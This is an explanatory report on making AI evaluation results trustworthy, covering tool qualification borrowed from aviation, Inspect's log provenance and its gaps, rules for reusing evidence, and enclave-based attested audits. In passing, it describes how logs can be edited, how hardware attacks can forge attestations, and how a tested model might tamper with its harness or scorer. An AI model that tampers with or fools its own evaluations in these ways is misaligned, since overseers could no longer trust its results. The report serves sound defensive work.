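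In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) compare AI safety work with the engineering of critical systems such as aircraft flight controls. They think AI developers can adopt much of the overall process: describing the system's surroundings, identifying hazards, checking that the safety requirements address them, and setting out the argument in an assurance case. They also recommend separate, simpler components that monitor the main system while it runs.

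They say a system's developers need basic quality procedures and configuration management before anyone can trust it. People have to know what the system is, what the evidence relates to, and where the development records came from. An evaluation log that doesn't identify the scorer falls short of this minimum, however good the test is.

Aircraft verification is harder to transfer to AI. It relies largely on engineers understanding how a program works, and nobody understands a trained model in that detail. Evaluators therefore fall back on methods such as random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), which Bloomfield and Rushby say "deliver very low confidence". Developers of general-purpose models also don't know every setting in which people will use their models, so they can't do a full hazard analysis on their own.

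Even in aviation, good verification isn't enough to prevent accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify software against its requirements, and they trace the failures to the requirements themselves. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the developers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

Aviation's tool rules should transfer to AI more easily than its rules for flight software, because a flag scorer, unlike the model it grades, is an ordinary program whose job people can specify and test. In the earlier calculation, qualifying the scorer would lower *q*, the probability that the tool is compromised, but would not make a sound test better at separating safe models from unsafe ones. Someone would also have to decide what counts as Level A for an AI model. Pothon notes that DO-330 lets other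 industries set their own criteria and levels.

### Evaluation software that changes every week

Pothon's conditions for reusing a qualified tool without further work include the same version, requirements and environment. If the tool or its environment changes, the FAA expects the developer to analyse the effect and verify the tool again. The harness with 13 revisions in five weeks would have needed such an analysis each time. Teams that release a new scorer every few days may object that they can't keep qualifying it.

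Developers of uncrewed aircraft have similarly complained that qualification limits their choice of tools and "restrains the innovation opportunities". The Forum for Aeronautical Software replies that the process is less daunting than it looks, and that developers can avoid qualification by verifying the tool's output independently. An evaluation team could therefore change its scorer daily without qualifying it, as long as something else checked every grade.

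A person can check every grade in a small test. If regrading a transcript took ten minutes, an invented figure, 40 transcripts would take less than seven hours. The 6,390 attempts that the UK AI Security Institute analysed would take 1,065 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person. Checking a sample would take less time and might reveal a common fault, but the other grades would remain unchecked.

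A second program can check the grades instead, if the developer qualifies that program. Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues showed in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* that this was feasible for Kind 2, a complex tool that tries to prove statements about a design. Kind 2 wrote out each proof in a form that a separate program could check, so the developer could qualify the proof checker instead of Kind 2.

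For hacking exercises, the checker could be a few lines of code that search each transcript for the known flag. It would need to change only when the rules for a correct flag changed, even if the team often revised the rest of the harness. Pothon lists what a developer must consider when a qualified tool checks an unqualified one. The checker has to cover everything that needs verifying, and the developer has to configure it properly. The two tools must not share a fault, for instance through a common library, and the unqualified tool must not be able to interfere with the checker. Running the checker on a separate machine would help prevent interference.

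Agreement between two unqualified scorers would not automatically exempt them from qualification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *DO-330/ED-215 Section 11.5 Dissimilar Tools* (2017) explains that using two different tools can change whether they need qualification and at what level, but the developer still has to determine this and meet the applicable objectives.

Independent checking therefore answers the objection well when a small program can recognise a correct answer. It works less well for long written replies graded by a judge model, because a full check would require people to read every reply. In that case, the team may have to stop changing the software for a while. Aviation requires qualification only when a developer relies on the tool's result for approval. A team following the same principle could revise its scorer freely during development, then qualify one version and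 use it unchanged for the test that the safety case cites.

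## What an evaluation record can show: the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect

An evaluator who chooses one version of the software still needs a record of which version ran. Inspect, the open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), writes such a record for every test. Its logs are a good guide to what an evaluation record contains in late 2026 and what an outsider still has to take on trust.

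AISI released Inspect in May 2024, and other evaluators have since built on it. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR runs its evaluations on a cloud platform built on top of it. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* says that the US Centre for AI Standards and Innovation has adopted some of the sandbox plugins. These organisations probably share a good deal of code, so matching scores from two of them are weaker evidence than matching scores from separately built tools.

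### The parts and where they come from

The core package, `inspect-ai`, loads the questions, calls the model, scores the replies and writes the log. A separate collection, Inspect Evals, supplies more than 200 ready-made tests. The collection began as a project with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, and Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* invites anyone to contribute. Inspect has built-in support for Docker sandboxes, and plugins add other kinds. For example, UK AISI maintains the Kubernetes and Proxmox plugins, and the company Meridian Labs maintains one for the cloud services Daytona and Modal.

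Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, which makes it harder for a model to alter the program that grades it. AISI says sandboxed agents may in future try to attack Inspect's Python code, and it is considering defences.

These parts reach a test machine in different ways:

| Part | Source | What identifies it | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core package, version 0.3.176 | PyPI | Published digests, but no PyPI attestation | April 2026 |
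| Daytona and Modal plugin, version 0.3.0 | PyPI | An attestation that names the release workflow | May 2026 |
| Inspect Evals | PyPI, or a copy of the GitHub repository | A commit, for the GitHub copy | 2026 |
| Default sandbox image | A public registry | A tag that its publisher can move | 20 November 2026 |
| Helper programs for the sandbox | Inside the ready-made core package, or a later download | The package's digest, in the first case only | 20 November 2026 |

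The first row is based on two facts. UK AISI's *Framework for large language model evaluations*, the PyPI page for version 0.3.176, shows that the upload did not use Trusted Publishing. PyPI's *Producing attestations* lists Trusted Publishing as a prerequisite for uploading attestations. PyPI's *Collection of sandboxes for Inspect AI* shows an attestation for Meridian's plugin. A team could therefore have run an attested plugin under an unattested framework.

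That describes one release of the core package, and AISI may have changed its method since. In mid-October, Inspect's changelog began listing a commit beside most entries, which could reflect a more automated release process but doesn't show how the package reached PyPI. It is also unclear whether releases of Inspect Evals or AISI's own sandbox plugins carry attestations. An evaluator can look up the PyPI page for the exact release, or avoid the question by reviewing a copy and pinning its digest.

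The sandbox image needs to be pinned separately. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* notes that the default image, `python:3.12-bookworm`, can change when its publisher releases an update, and explains how to pin it with a digest. The attacker exploited the same weakness in Trivy's version tags, although a change to the sandbox image would usually come from a routine update.

Inspect's precompiled helper programs are easier to overlook. Inspect copies them into the sandbox so that some of its tools can work there. The ready-made package includes them, but an installation built from the source package downloads them at first use, so the source package's digest doesn't identify them. An evaluator can fetch them in advance and record their digests. From version 0.3.287, released on 31 October, developers must give the helpers a new version number whenever anything that goes into building them changes.

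### What the log contains

UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference for the log format, lists several hundred fields as of 10 November 2026. They include package versions, the model's name, the name and location of the question set, the ID of each question, the scorers with their options, and limits on time and tokens. If the test code is in a git repository, the log records the repository's address, the commit, and whether there were uncommitted changes, but not the changes themselves.

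The log records any settings that someone changes during the run, who changed them and why. Inspect can combine these changes with the starting values to show the final settings. Such a log would show SecEval's five-token limit.

Inspect's logging code has had bugs too. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), a fix on 25 October stopped logged messages from changing when an agent edited them later in the run. Another, on 28 October, stopped agent commands from bypassing transcript recording. Anyone who rescored an older transcript may therefore have graded something slightly different from what the model wrote.

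### What an outsider has to take on trust

Inspect has functions for correcting a score after a run. They keep the old value and record an author, a reason and the time, which is useful for a team that wants an honest history. But the author's name is only text, and someone can load a log, change it and save it without using those functions. UK AISI's *Log Files* states, "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it".

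AISI advises people who open other people's logs to retry or rescore a test only if they trust the log. A log names the test's code and scorers, and Inspect runs that code when someone uses its retry or rescore commands. AISI's advice is hard for an outside reviewer to follow, since they would be rescoring the log precisely because they don't yet trust it. The reviewer can instead extract the transcripts and grade them with a separate scorer on an isolated machine.

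The model's identity is harder to check. The log contains the model name that the evaluator requested and any custom address for the service, but neither shows which weights produced the output. On 25 September, Inspect added support for LiteLLM's proxy, whose operator decides which model receives each request. If the proxy were compromised, for example by being started from October's malicious image, the log could show the expected name even if a different model had produced the output.

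An outsider could partly check an Inspect log against the model provider's records. Inspect logs an ID for each request to several providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, except when it sends requests in batches. The outsider could ask the provider whether it has a record of those requests and which model served them. By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for errors, so a team that expects an outside check should turn on full logging before the run.

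The institute's own infrastructure addresses part of this problem. AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to building an evaluation platform, on 18 June 2026, according to UK AISI. The announcement divides such a platform into five layers:

- *Evaluate* is the testing framework.
- *Isolate* runs tests safely, with stronger containment for riskier work.
- *Connect* sits between researchers and model providers, and lets an organisation audit calls and control costs.
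- *Run* gives researchers their machines, data and computing power.
- *Scale* hosts the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

The *Connect* layer matters most when a log is disputed. If different people control the gateway and the test machine, someone who edits the log would also have to edit the gateway's records to avoid a mismatch. Both records could still be wrong if the provider served a different model. The announcement only outlines the layers and doesn't discuss signatures or build provenance, but that isn't evidence that AISI neglects them. In July, the institute reported using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform.

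### A complete record for one run

Suppose a team reruns the invented test of 40 hacking exercises on 24 November 2026, using Inspect 0.3.287 and version 1.5 of the flag scorer, and the model again solves three. The table below lists what a record might contain to let an outsider check the result as far as possible. The last column shows what Inspect's log format supplied as of 10 November.

| Field | Entry | In the log? |
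|---|---|---|
| Result | 3 of 40 solved, with a grade for each exercise | Yes |
| Time | Start and finish, 24 November 2026 | Yes |
| Transcripts | Every message, reply and tool call | Yes, if sample logging is on |
| Settings | Reply limit, time limit, number of attempts, changes during the run | Yes |
| Test code | Repository, commit, no uncommitted changes | Yes, if the code is in a git repository |
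| Packages | Version and digest of Inspect, the scorer and the model client library | Versions only |
| Question set | Name, location, 40 exercise IDs, digest | All but the digest |
| Sandbox | Type, configuration file, image digest | Type and configuration file |
| Helper programs | Digest | No |
| Model | Name and address of the service | As the team entered them |
| Weights | Digest, signed by the model's developer | No |
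| Provider's records | ID of each request | For several providers |
| Edits | None since the run | Only those made with Inspect's editing functions |
| Signature | The team's signature over the finished log, with a public timestamp | No |
| Proof of the run | Evidence from secure hardware that this code and model produced the 3 | No |

"No" means only that the format has no dedicated field. Inspect lets evaluators add their own information to a log, so a short script could calculate the missing digests before the first question and record them there. A lock file would also be worth saving, because the list of package versions isn't documented as complete in AISI's reference.

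The signature has to be stored separately, because adding it to the log would change the log's digest. The team should sign the log as soon as the run ends. If it corrects a score later, it can sign the new version and keep the old one so readers can compare them. The public timestamp shows that nobody has changed the file since it was signed, but not that its contents were true.

With a few hours of preparation, the team could supply everything except the digest of the weights, which has to come from the model's developer, and the proof of the run, which needs special hardware.

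### When an old result still counts

The complete record would identify Inspect 0.3.287. A month later, the team may have a newer version of Inspect and a slightly different model, and repeating the whole test would be expensive. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, set out when a developer may reuse an old result. They accept a record for a new release only if all six of these conditions hold:

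1. Someone with authority to report that test signed the record.
2. The rules for the test are the same, including its list of inputs, its expiry period and who may sign.
3. The system's intended use, setting and risk level are the same.
4. Every listed input has the same digest as before.
5. The record has not expired.
6. The result was a pass.

A program called the *gate* checks the conditions. It fails closed, meaning that if it can't confirm every condition, it rejects the evidence and holds the release until someone supplies a valid record. The gate doesn't use the output of the program that decides which tests to rerun, so a fault in that program can delay a release but can't allow one without valid evidence.

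Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tested three gates against nine manipulations and faults. A gate that trusted the test-planning program stopped one. A gate that checked signatures, but not who had signed or for which inputs, stopped three. For example, it accepted a robustness result signed by the model's own team and a fairness result for an older dataset. The full gate stopped eight. None of the gates caught the ninth, a change to the definition of the groups in a fairness test whose list of inputs omitted that definition.

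### How often the list of inputs is incomplete

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla measured how common this gap is in public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC). This tool divides a machine-learning project into stages and reruns a stage only if its definition or one of its listed inputs or settings has changed. They replayed 38,083 commits from 714 projects and compared each stage's listed inputs and settings with the code and settings it actually referred to.

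DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of the work, but in 3.3% of commits it reused at least one result after an unlisted piece of code or configuration had changed. This happened in 218 projects (31%). Evaluation stages made up 15% of all stages but accounted for 29% of these stale results. In one project, DVC reused results after a change to the unlisted system prompt for the AI agents being tested.

Many of the changes were harmless. The researchers read 40 cases by hand and found a real missing input in 36, but only 14 of the changes could plausibly have altered the result, or roughly 1.2% of commits. They also tried to rerun 40 flagged stages and got a usable comparison in three, one of which produced a different output. Most of the others failed because of missing files, missing packages or other errors. Three comparisons are too few to estimate a rate, but the failures suggest how hard it would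 be for an outsider to repeat somebody else's test.

One case came from the assessor's office in Cook County, Illinois, which publishes the software it uses to estimate home values for tax purposes. In January 2024 a developer corrected a line in the script that evaluates those estimates. The script was supposed to use 1 instead of any estimate below 1, but it had been using 1 instead of every estimate above 1. DVC's list of inputs left out the script, so DVC would have kept the old evaluation results after the correction. The office added its scripts to the lists that August. In the replay, 83 of the 264 commits before that change had stale results, and none of the 141 after it did.

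Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared several remedies:

| Rule for rerunning stages | Work avoided | Commits with a stale result |
|---|---|---|
| Listed inputs only | 83.4% | 3.3% |
| Also add all the project code that each stage imports | 81.6% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything if an unlisted code or settings file changes | 45.3% | 0.4% |

Adding imported code automatically is clearly the best value. Random checks did less well. If a team reruns a share *ρ* of its reused results for each release, a missing input that matters in *n* releases escapes every check with probability

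$$(1-\rho)^n$$

With a 10% share and ten releases, that is about 35%. In the replay, rerunning 10% of reused results and fixing each gap this exposed cut the number of commits with stale results by only 22%, because new gaps kept appearing.

These figures come from public repositories, which include many student and personal projects, and most commits are not releases. The 3.3% also excludes changes to the installed packages, and would rise to 13.2% if every such change mattered. The gate works only if authorised signers report honestly and keep their keys safe. October's attack on LiteLLM shows how that condition can fail.

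### Applying the conditions to Inspect

Inspect changes quickly. AISI released 24 versions between 16 September and 31 October 2026, about one every two days, and several of them could change a score:

- Version 0.3.264 began accepting multiple-choice answers with certain formatting around the letter, which it had previously marked wrong.
- Version 0.3.273 fixed a fault that could make the wrong model grade the replies when a team tested several models on one task.
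- Version 0.3.277 stopped two scorers from giving full marks when the correct answer was effectively blank.
- Version 0.3.278 changed the order of text and images in some prompts, and AISI warned that scores might shift.

If the team's list of inputs contains only its own repository, an old result would still satisfy all six conditions after any of these updates. If the list also includes the digest of the Inspect package, every update invalidates the result, even one that only repairs the log viewer. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla allow the policy to state in advance which differences don't matter, in a rule that reviewers can inspect. Under such a rule, the team could compare the source code of the two Inspect versions and keep the result if none of the files its test uses had changed.

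Reading the changelog would be quicker but less reliable. The only entry for version 0.3.279 is "Internal improvements."

If only the scorer has changed, the team can rescore the saved transcripts instead of repeating the whole evaluation. It must run the model again if the prompts, the model client library or the sandbox has changed, because the old transcripts no longer show what the model would do.

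A single score can also combine results from old and new versions of the software. Since version 0.3.270, Inspect can extend an earlier run when its question set has grown, keeping the old answers and running only the new questions. The same version changed the `f1` scorer, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, so that it counts repeated words. If the correct answer is "New York, New York" and the model replies "New York", the old rule ignores the repetition and gives 1, while the new rule matches two of the four words and gives 0.67. A team that extended an old test with the new version could have averaged scores from both rules, unless it rescored the old answers first.

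## Tying a result to the code and model that produced it: Attestable Audits

The record for the invented hacking test lacked two entries that the team couldn't supply on its own: a signed digest of the model's weights, and proof that this code and this model produced the score of 3. Code signing and build provenance can't supply that proof because they cover the program, not the score. The position paper *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, May 2026) calls the missing property *experiment nonrepudiation*. A result has this property if a tamper-evident record ties the reported numbers to a specific computation and the author can't later alter or deny that record.

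Sharing code doesn't prove that it produced a paper's results. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four security conferences, which found that 40% came with code or other material and that only 44% of that material ran. Even when the code runs, this shows only that it can produce results, not that it produced the reported ones.

### Recording a run from outside the script

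K-Veritas monitors a run without changing it. The author types `kveritas run` in front of the usual command, and the tool captures the script's printed output, extracts the reported metrics, computes digests of the source files before and after the run, and samples processor and GPU usage. At the end it reduces the whole session to one digest and sends that to a separate service, which signs it with a key the author never holds. K-Veritas also registers every run with the service, including failed ones, so an author who reports only the best of ten runs can hide the other nine only by doing them without the tool.

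Let *R* be the record that K-Veritas made, and let *R*\* and *σ*\* be a record and signature that a cheat offers in its place. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\left[\text{Verify}(R^*, \sigma^*) = 1 \ \land\ R^* \neq R\right] \leq \varepsilon_{\text{sig}} + \varepsilon_{\text{hash}}$$

The terms on the right are the chances of forging a signature and of finding two inputs with the same digest, both practically zero. But *R* contains only what K-Veritas observed. Someone who modifies the operating system can give the tool false readings, and Keita and Homan concede that a program running under that operating system can't prevent this. They name hardware-backed attestation as the next step.

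### Remote attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an *enclave*, moves trust from the operating system to the processor. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a new, separate temporary key so the machine's owner can't read it.

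As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes the digest of the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. These digests are the *measurements*. The chip signs them in an attestation report, and an outsider who checks the report is performing *remote attestation*. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks:

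1. The signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate.
2. The measurements match those of the software that the outsider expects.
3. The report contains a random value that the outsider has just chosen, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

The second check depends on reproducible builds. Without them, as Trask and colleagues point out, an outsider learns that the enclave runs some fixed software but not which software. The chip's lowest-level code is closed, so users have to trust it.

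### Three protocols

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) apply remote attestation to AI safety tests. They assume that the developer won't share the model's weights, that the auditor will show the test only to a regulator, and that both are using somebody else's computers. Each of their three protocols begins with an enclave that starts, creates a fresh key pair, and publishes an attestation covering its software and public key. The other parties check the attestation, then use the public key to send encrypted files that only this enclave can read.

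The first protocol prepares the model. Enclaves may have too little memory for the full model, *M*, so the enclave *quantizes* it, storing each weight with fewer bits. It computes digests of *M* and the smaller version, *M<sub>q</sub>*, and signs them together. The signed statement goes into a transparency log, and the developer gets *M<sub>q</sub>* back in encrypted form. Outsiders can then confirm that *M<sub>q</sub>* came from *M* without seeing either.

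During the audit, the developer sends *M<sub>q</sub>* and the auditor sends the audit code and the questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and produces one overall result, *R*. It then computes one digest for the model and another for the code and questions together, and signs both. Finally, it publishes the result and the attestation and shuts down.

In the last protocol, which is for the public, a new enclave fetches the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its own attestation. When the developer loads a model, the enclave compares the model's digest with the one in the log and shuts down if they differ. A user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the reply with an attestation covering the model's digest, the prompt, the reply and the score. If the reply is harmful, the user can show a regulator which audited model produced it. A developer who had one model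 tested and released another could not produce matching attestations.

| Protocol | What the enclave hashes | What it signs, along with its own measurements | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The full model and the quantized model | Both digests | The attestation |
| Audit | The quantized model; the audit code and questions | Both digests, and the score according to the text | The score and the attestation |
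| Serve | The model that the developer loads | The model's digest, the prompt, the reply and the score | The enclave's starting attestation; the one for each reply goes only to the user |

The audit row needs its qualification because the paper is inconsistent about whether the attestation binds the score. Schnabl and colleagues write that it does, but in their pseudocode the enclave signs only the two digests and publishes the score separately. If a system were built exactly that way, its attestation would prove that this audit ran on this model, but not which score it produced. Adding the score to the signed data would fix this, as the pseudocode for serving users already does.

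The attestation of the preparation step shows where *M<sub>q</sub>* came from, but not that it behaves like *M*. Schnabl and colleagues say this step lets a developer release the full model while convincing others that the audit of *M<sub>q</sub>* is a valid approximation. But quantizing can make a model less capable, so a low score from *M<sub>q</sub>* is weak support for a claim that *M* can't carry out a cyberattack. Stronger support would require testing how much capability *M<sub>q</sub>* lost, or auditing the version that the developer will release.

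### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built the system on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, and ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, quantized to 4 bits per weight. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions from MMLU, news summaries from XSum, and provocative user messages from ToxicChat. They compared the enclave with two ordinary machines running the same quantized model and with a graphics processor (GPU) running the model at 16 bits.

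| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary, 4 cores | Ordinary, 8 cores | GPU, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the ordinary four-core machine ($2.61 against $0.12). The enclave cost $5.80, or about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the difference comes from running a language model without a GPU. The enclave itself accounts for only a small part, since it ran just 10% slower than the ordinary four-core machine and cost about twice as much mainly because it needed a larger machine.

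Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens on each of 40 hacking exercises. This would take 60 hours and cost about $23 on the prototype, compared with 33 minutes and 48 cents on the GPU. A developer deciding whether to release a model could easily afford the $23. The limit on model size is a much greater problem, because people worry about the hacking skills of models much larger than a quantized 8-billion-parameter one.

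The lower accuracy has little to do with the enclave, since the ordinary machines scored about the same. Part of it comes from replies that the scorer couldn't read. Without those, the enclave's accuracy was 57.4%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences among the three quantized runs to random sampling of the model's words, and a spread from 48.6% to 52.6% is unremarkable with 500 questions. Because of this variation, an outsider who repeated the test might get a different score from an honest auditor's, so a mismatch wouldn't show whether the auditor had reported the real score. An attestation that includes the score lets the outsider check this without rerunning the test.

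### Proofs that need no special hardware

A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids the need to trust a chip. It lets a developer show that a computation produced a certain output without revealing the model or making the checker repeat the work. In machine learning, this method is called zkML. The evidence would be mathematical, so a leaked manufacturer's key couldn't undermine it.

The obstacle is the computation needed to create the proof. Schnabl and colleagues describe zkML as orders of magnitude slower than their method. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered it prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters and called it a medium-to-long-term alternative. He rates computing on encrypted data and splitting a computation among several parties as similarly impractical for large language models.

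A proof of inference also covers only the step from prompt to reply. The scorer, the aggregation and the choice of questions would each need their own proof or some other check. Scoring by searching for a flag takes very little computation compared with running the model, so it should be far easier to prove.

### Enclaves with GPUs

When Schnabl and colleagues wrote their paper, the available enclaves couldn't spread a model over several GPUs. They expected a version on a suitable GPU to bring the overhead down to about five times. By June 2026 the overhead was much lower. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran seven models on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200 chips, changing only whether the protection was on. With well-configured software, protected inference was about 1–3% slower. One model, with 229 billion parameters,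 ran on four of the chips with a loss of about 1.5%.

Standard software did much worse, with losses of 30–40%. The GPU calculates at its normal speed in protected mode, but encrypting its communications takes time. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction the main processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a small test program that sent about 181 instructions per step of text generation, protection made each step 2.4 times as long. When the program recorded the instructions in advance and sent them as one batch, protection made each step 4% longer.

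Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so they have an interest in reporting a low figure, although the paired design makes the test easy for others to repeat. They did not measure start-up and attestation time, check whether the protection withstands an attack, or test a large model that needs several machines. But for anything that fits on one machine, cost and speed are no longer good reasons to avoid attested evaluation.

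### Pilots with real models

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early trial involving Anthropic, the nonprofit OpenMined and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's data. The process took 28 minutes with everybody on a call. Transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

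In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which both sides kept material confidential. Its main purpose was secrecy, since a model that has seen the questions during training can get an inflated score (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI used unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and the Singapore institute used its own. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or replies.

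The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives no scores, and it shows that the AVERI test did not tie a score to a computation as Attestable Audits would. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the replies, so the enclave provided evidence about how the replies were produced but not about the grades. A safety case citing those grades would still need evidence about the grading.

Google owned the model and the cloud used in the pilot, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. The operating system inside the enclave is open source, but outsiders can't reproduce its individual builds because each build requires private signing keys. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much engineering work. Trask and colleagues disclose all of this and say that AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement. The pilot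 gives little new evidence about the model's identity to someone who already trusts Google to run the declared model, and anyone without that trust would want a different company to check the attestation.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is at an earlier stage. In March 2026 it signed a research agreement with OpenMined on confidential evaluations. NIST's announcement, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), describes planned research and reports no completed test. For academic research, *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) proposes repeating a study's calculations in an enclave and keeping the attestation report.

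### Changes after the measurement

Measurements describe software when it loads. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote login, where an administrator could change the program after an outsider had checked its digest. Enclave software therefore has to disable remote login, and outsiders have to confirm that it does.

Files that arrive later need their own digests, so Attestable Audits hashes the model and the test separately. After auditing WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service, Trail of Bits likewise advised developers to measure critical data and never trust anything unmeasured (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). In an evaluation, that includes settings, such as SecEval's five-token limit, and the practice server in a hacking exercise. If the server runs outside the enclave, whoever controls it could remove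 the flag, and the enclave would correctly attest that the model failed, even though the exercise was impossible.

The model under test might also interfere with the audit. In the pseudocode by Schnabl and colleagues, the model and the audit code run in the same sandbox. The sandbox protects the enclave's own functions from both, but the pseudocode shows no barrier between the model's code and the scorer. Inspect's arrangement, with the scorer outside the sandbox, would be safer. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to alter its harness or sandbox, the digest would stop matching and the machine would halt. That would require the enclave to repeat its measurements during the run, because a digest computed at the start doesn't change when the software does.

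### Attacks on the hardware

All of this evidence depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. Anyone who extracts such a key can sign a report for a test that ran outside any enclave, or never ran at all, and the report will pass every check.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two practical attacks on enclaves published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker installs a small device between a computer's memory and its socket. Both exploit the way current enclaves encrypt memory. The same data at the same address is encrypted identically every time, so patterns remain visible. Fixing this requires new hardware. According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail works against recent Intel and AMD enclaves and also breaks the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, because that attestation relies on the processor's enclave. Using GPU enclaves for speed therefore doesn't avoid the weakness.

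*TEE Anchor* notes that an attacker needs physical access to the machine, so guarded data centres are safer. Guards help against outsiders, but in an AI evaluation the party with the strongest motive to fake a result may be the developer, who may own the data centre. An auditor can reduce this risk by choosing a cloud company with no stake in the outcome.

Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports one that uses only software to extract a root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. An auditor therefore has to check which chips a test will use and whether anyone has broken them. A later discovery can also cast doubt on old results, since signatures that were once convincing may become easy to forge.

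### Several makers' hardware

Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that everyone must trust the hardware's maker, which for their prototype is Amazon. They propose running every step independently on enclaves from several makers and letting each party choose which attestation to trust. This makes a result harder to forge, but it also raises the risk of a leak, because a single broken enclave can expose the model and the questions.

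Suppose that three makers' enclaves each have a 2% chance of being broken, independently of one another. If an auditor accepts a result only when all three agree, the chances of a forged result and of a leak are

$$0.02^3 = 0.000008 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.98^3 \approx 0.059$$

Compared with using one enclave, the risk of forgery falls from one in 50 to one in 125,000, but the risk of a leak almost triples. The forgery risk falls only if the auditor requires all the attestations to agree. An auditor who relies on just one of them is no better protected against forgery than with a single enclave.

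It is also doubtful that the enclaves would fail independently, since TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD. The risk of a common flaw limits how much the extra enclaves can add, as it does with two testing tools that share a library. Random sampling makes the scores harder to compare, because three untampered runs may give three different scores. The auditor would have to allow for some difference, and a forger could move a score within that range.

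Whether the extra runs are worthwhile depends on what needs protecting. If the model's weights are already public and the questions will be published after the test, a leak does little harm. For a secret model and a reusable set of dangerous questions, one well-guarded enclave may be better.

### A flawed scorer gets a valid attestation

An enclave will produce a genuine attestation even if the test is flawed. If it had run SecEval with the original five-token limit, it would have attested the 0.3% result. If the auditor's package had contained a malicious client library, the digest would have covered that library too. Bicakci makes the same point about AI-assisted grant reviews, where attestation shows that the declared model and scoring rules processed the unmodified input, but not that the decision was good.

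In Attestable Audits, the public sees a digest of the audit code but not the code itself, so only the auditor and the regulator can look for mistakes, which makes a faulty test harder to correct. An auditor could publish the scorer and keep only the questions secret. The enclave would then have to sign separate digests for the scorer and the questions, because outsiders can't check a published scorer against a single digest that also covers secret questions.

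An older paper, *Hardware-Enforced Integrity and Provenance for Distributed Code Deployments* (Melara and Bowman, 2021), suggests how to add a judgement about quality. It proposes running the tools that build and test software in enclaves and having independent "vetting authorities" certify each tool. Users could choose which authorities to trust, or require approval from several. For an evaluation, the certificate could identify a scorer by its digest and state that somebody had tested it on transcripts with known correct grades, much as aviation requires for its verification tools. Since the enclave would show that this scorer ran, the certificate would give a reason to believe its grades.

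Attestation helps even when reviewers miss a fault. If someone later discovers that a scorer rejects correct flags with a trailing space, the auditor can use the scorer's digest to find every published result that used it and withdraw only those.
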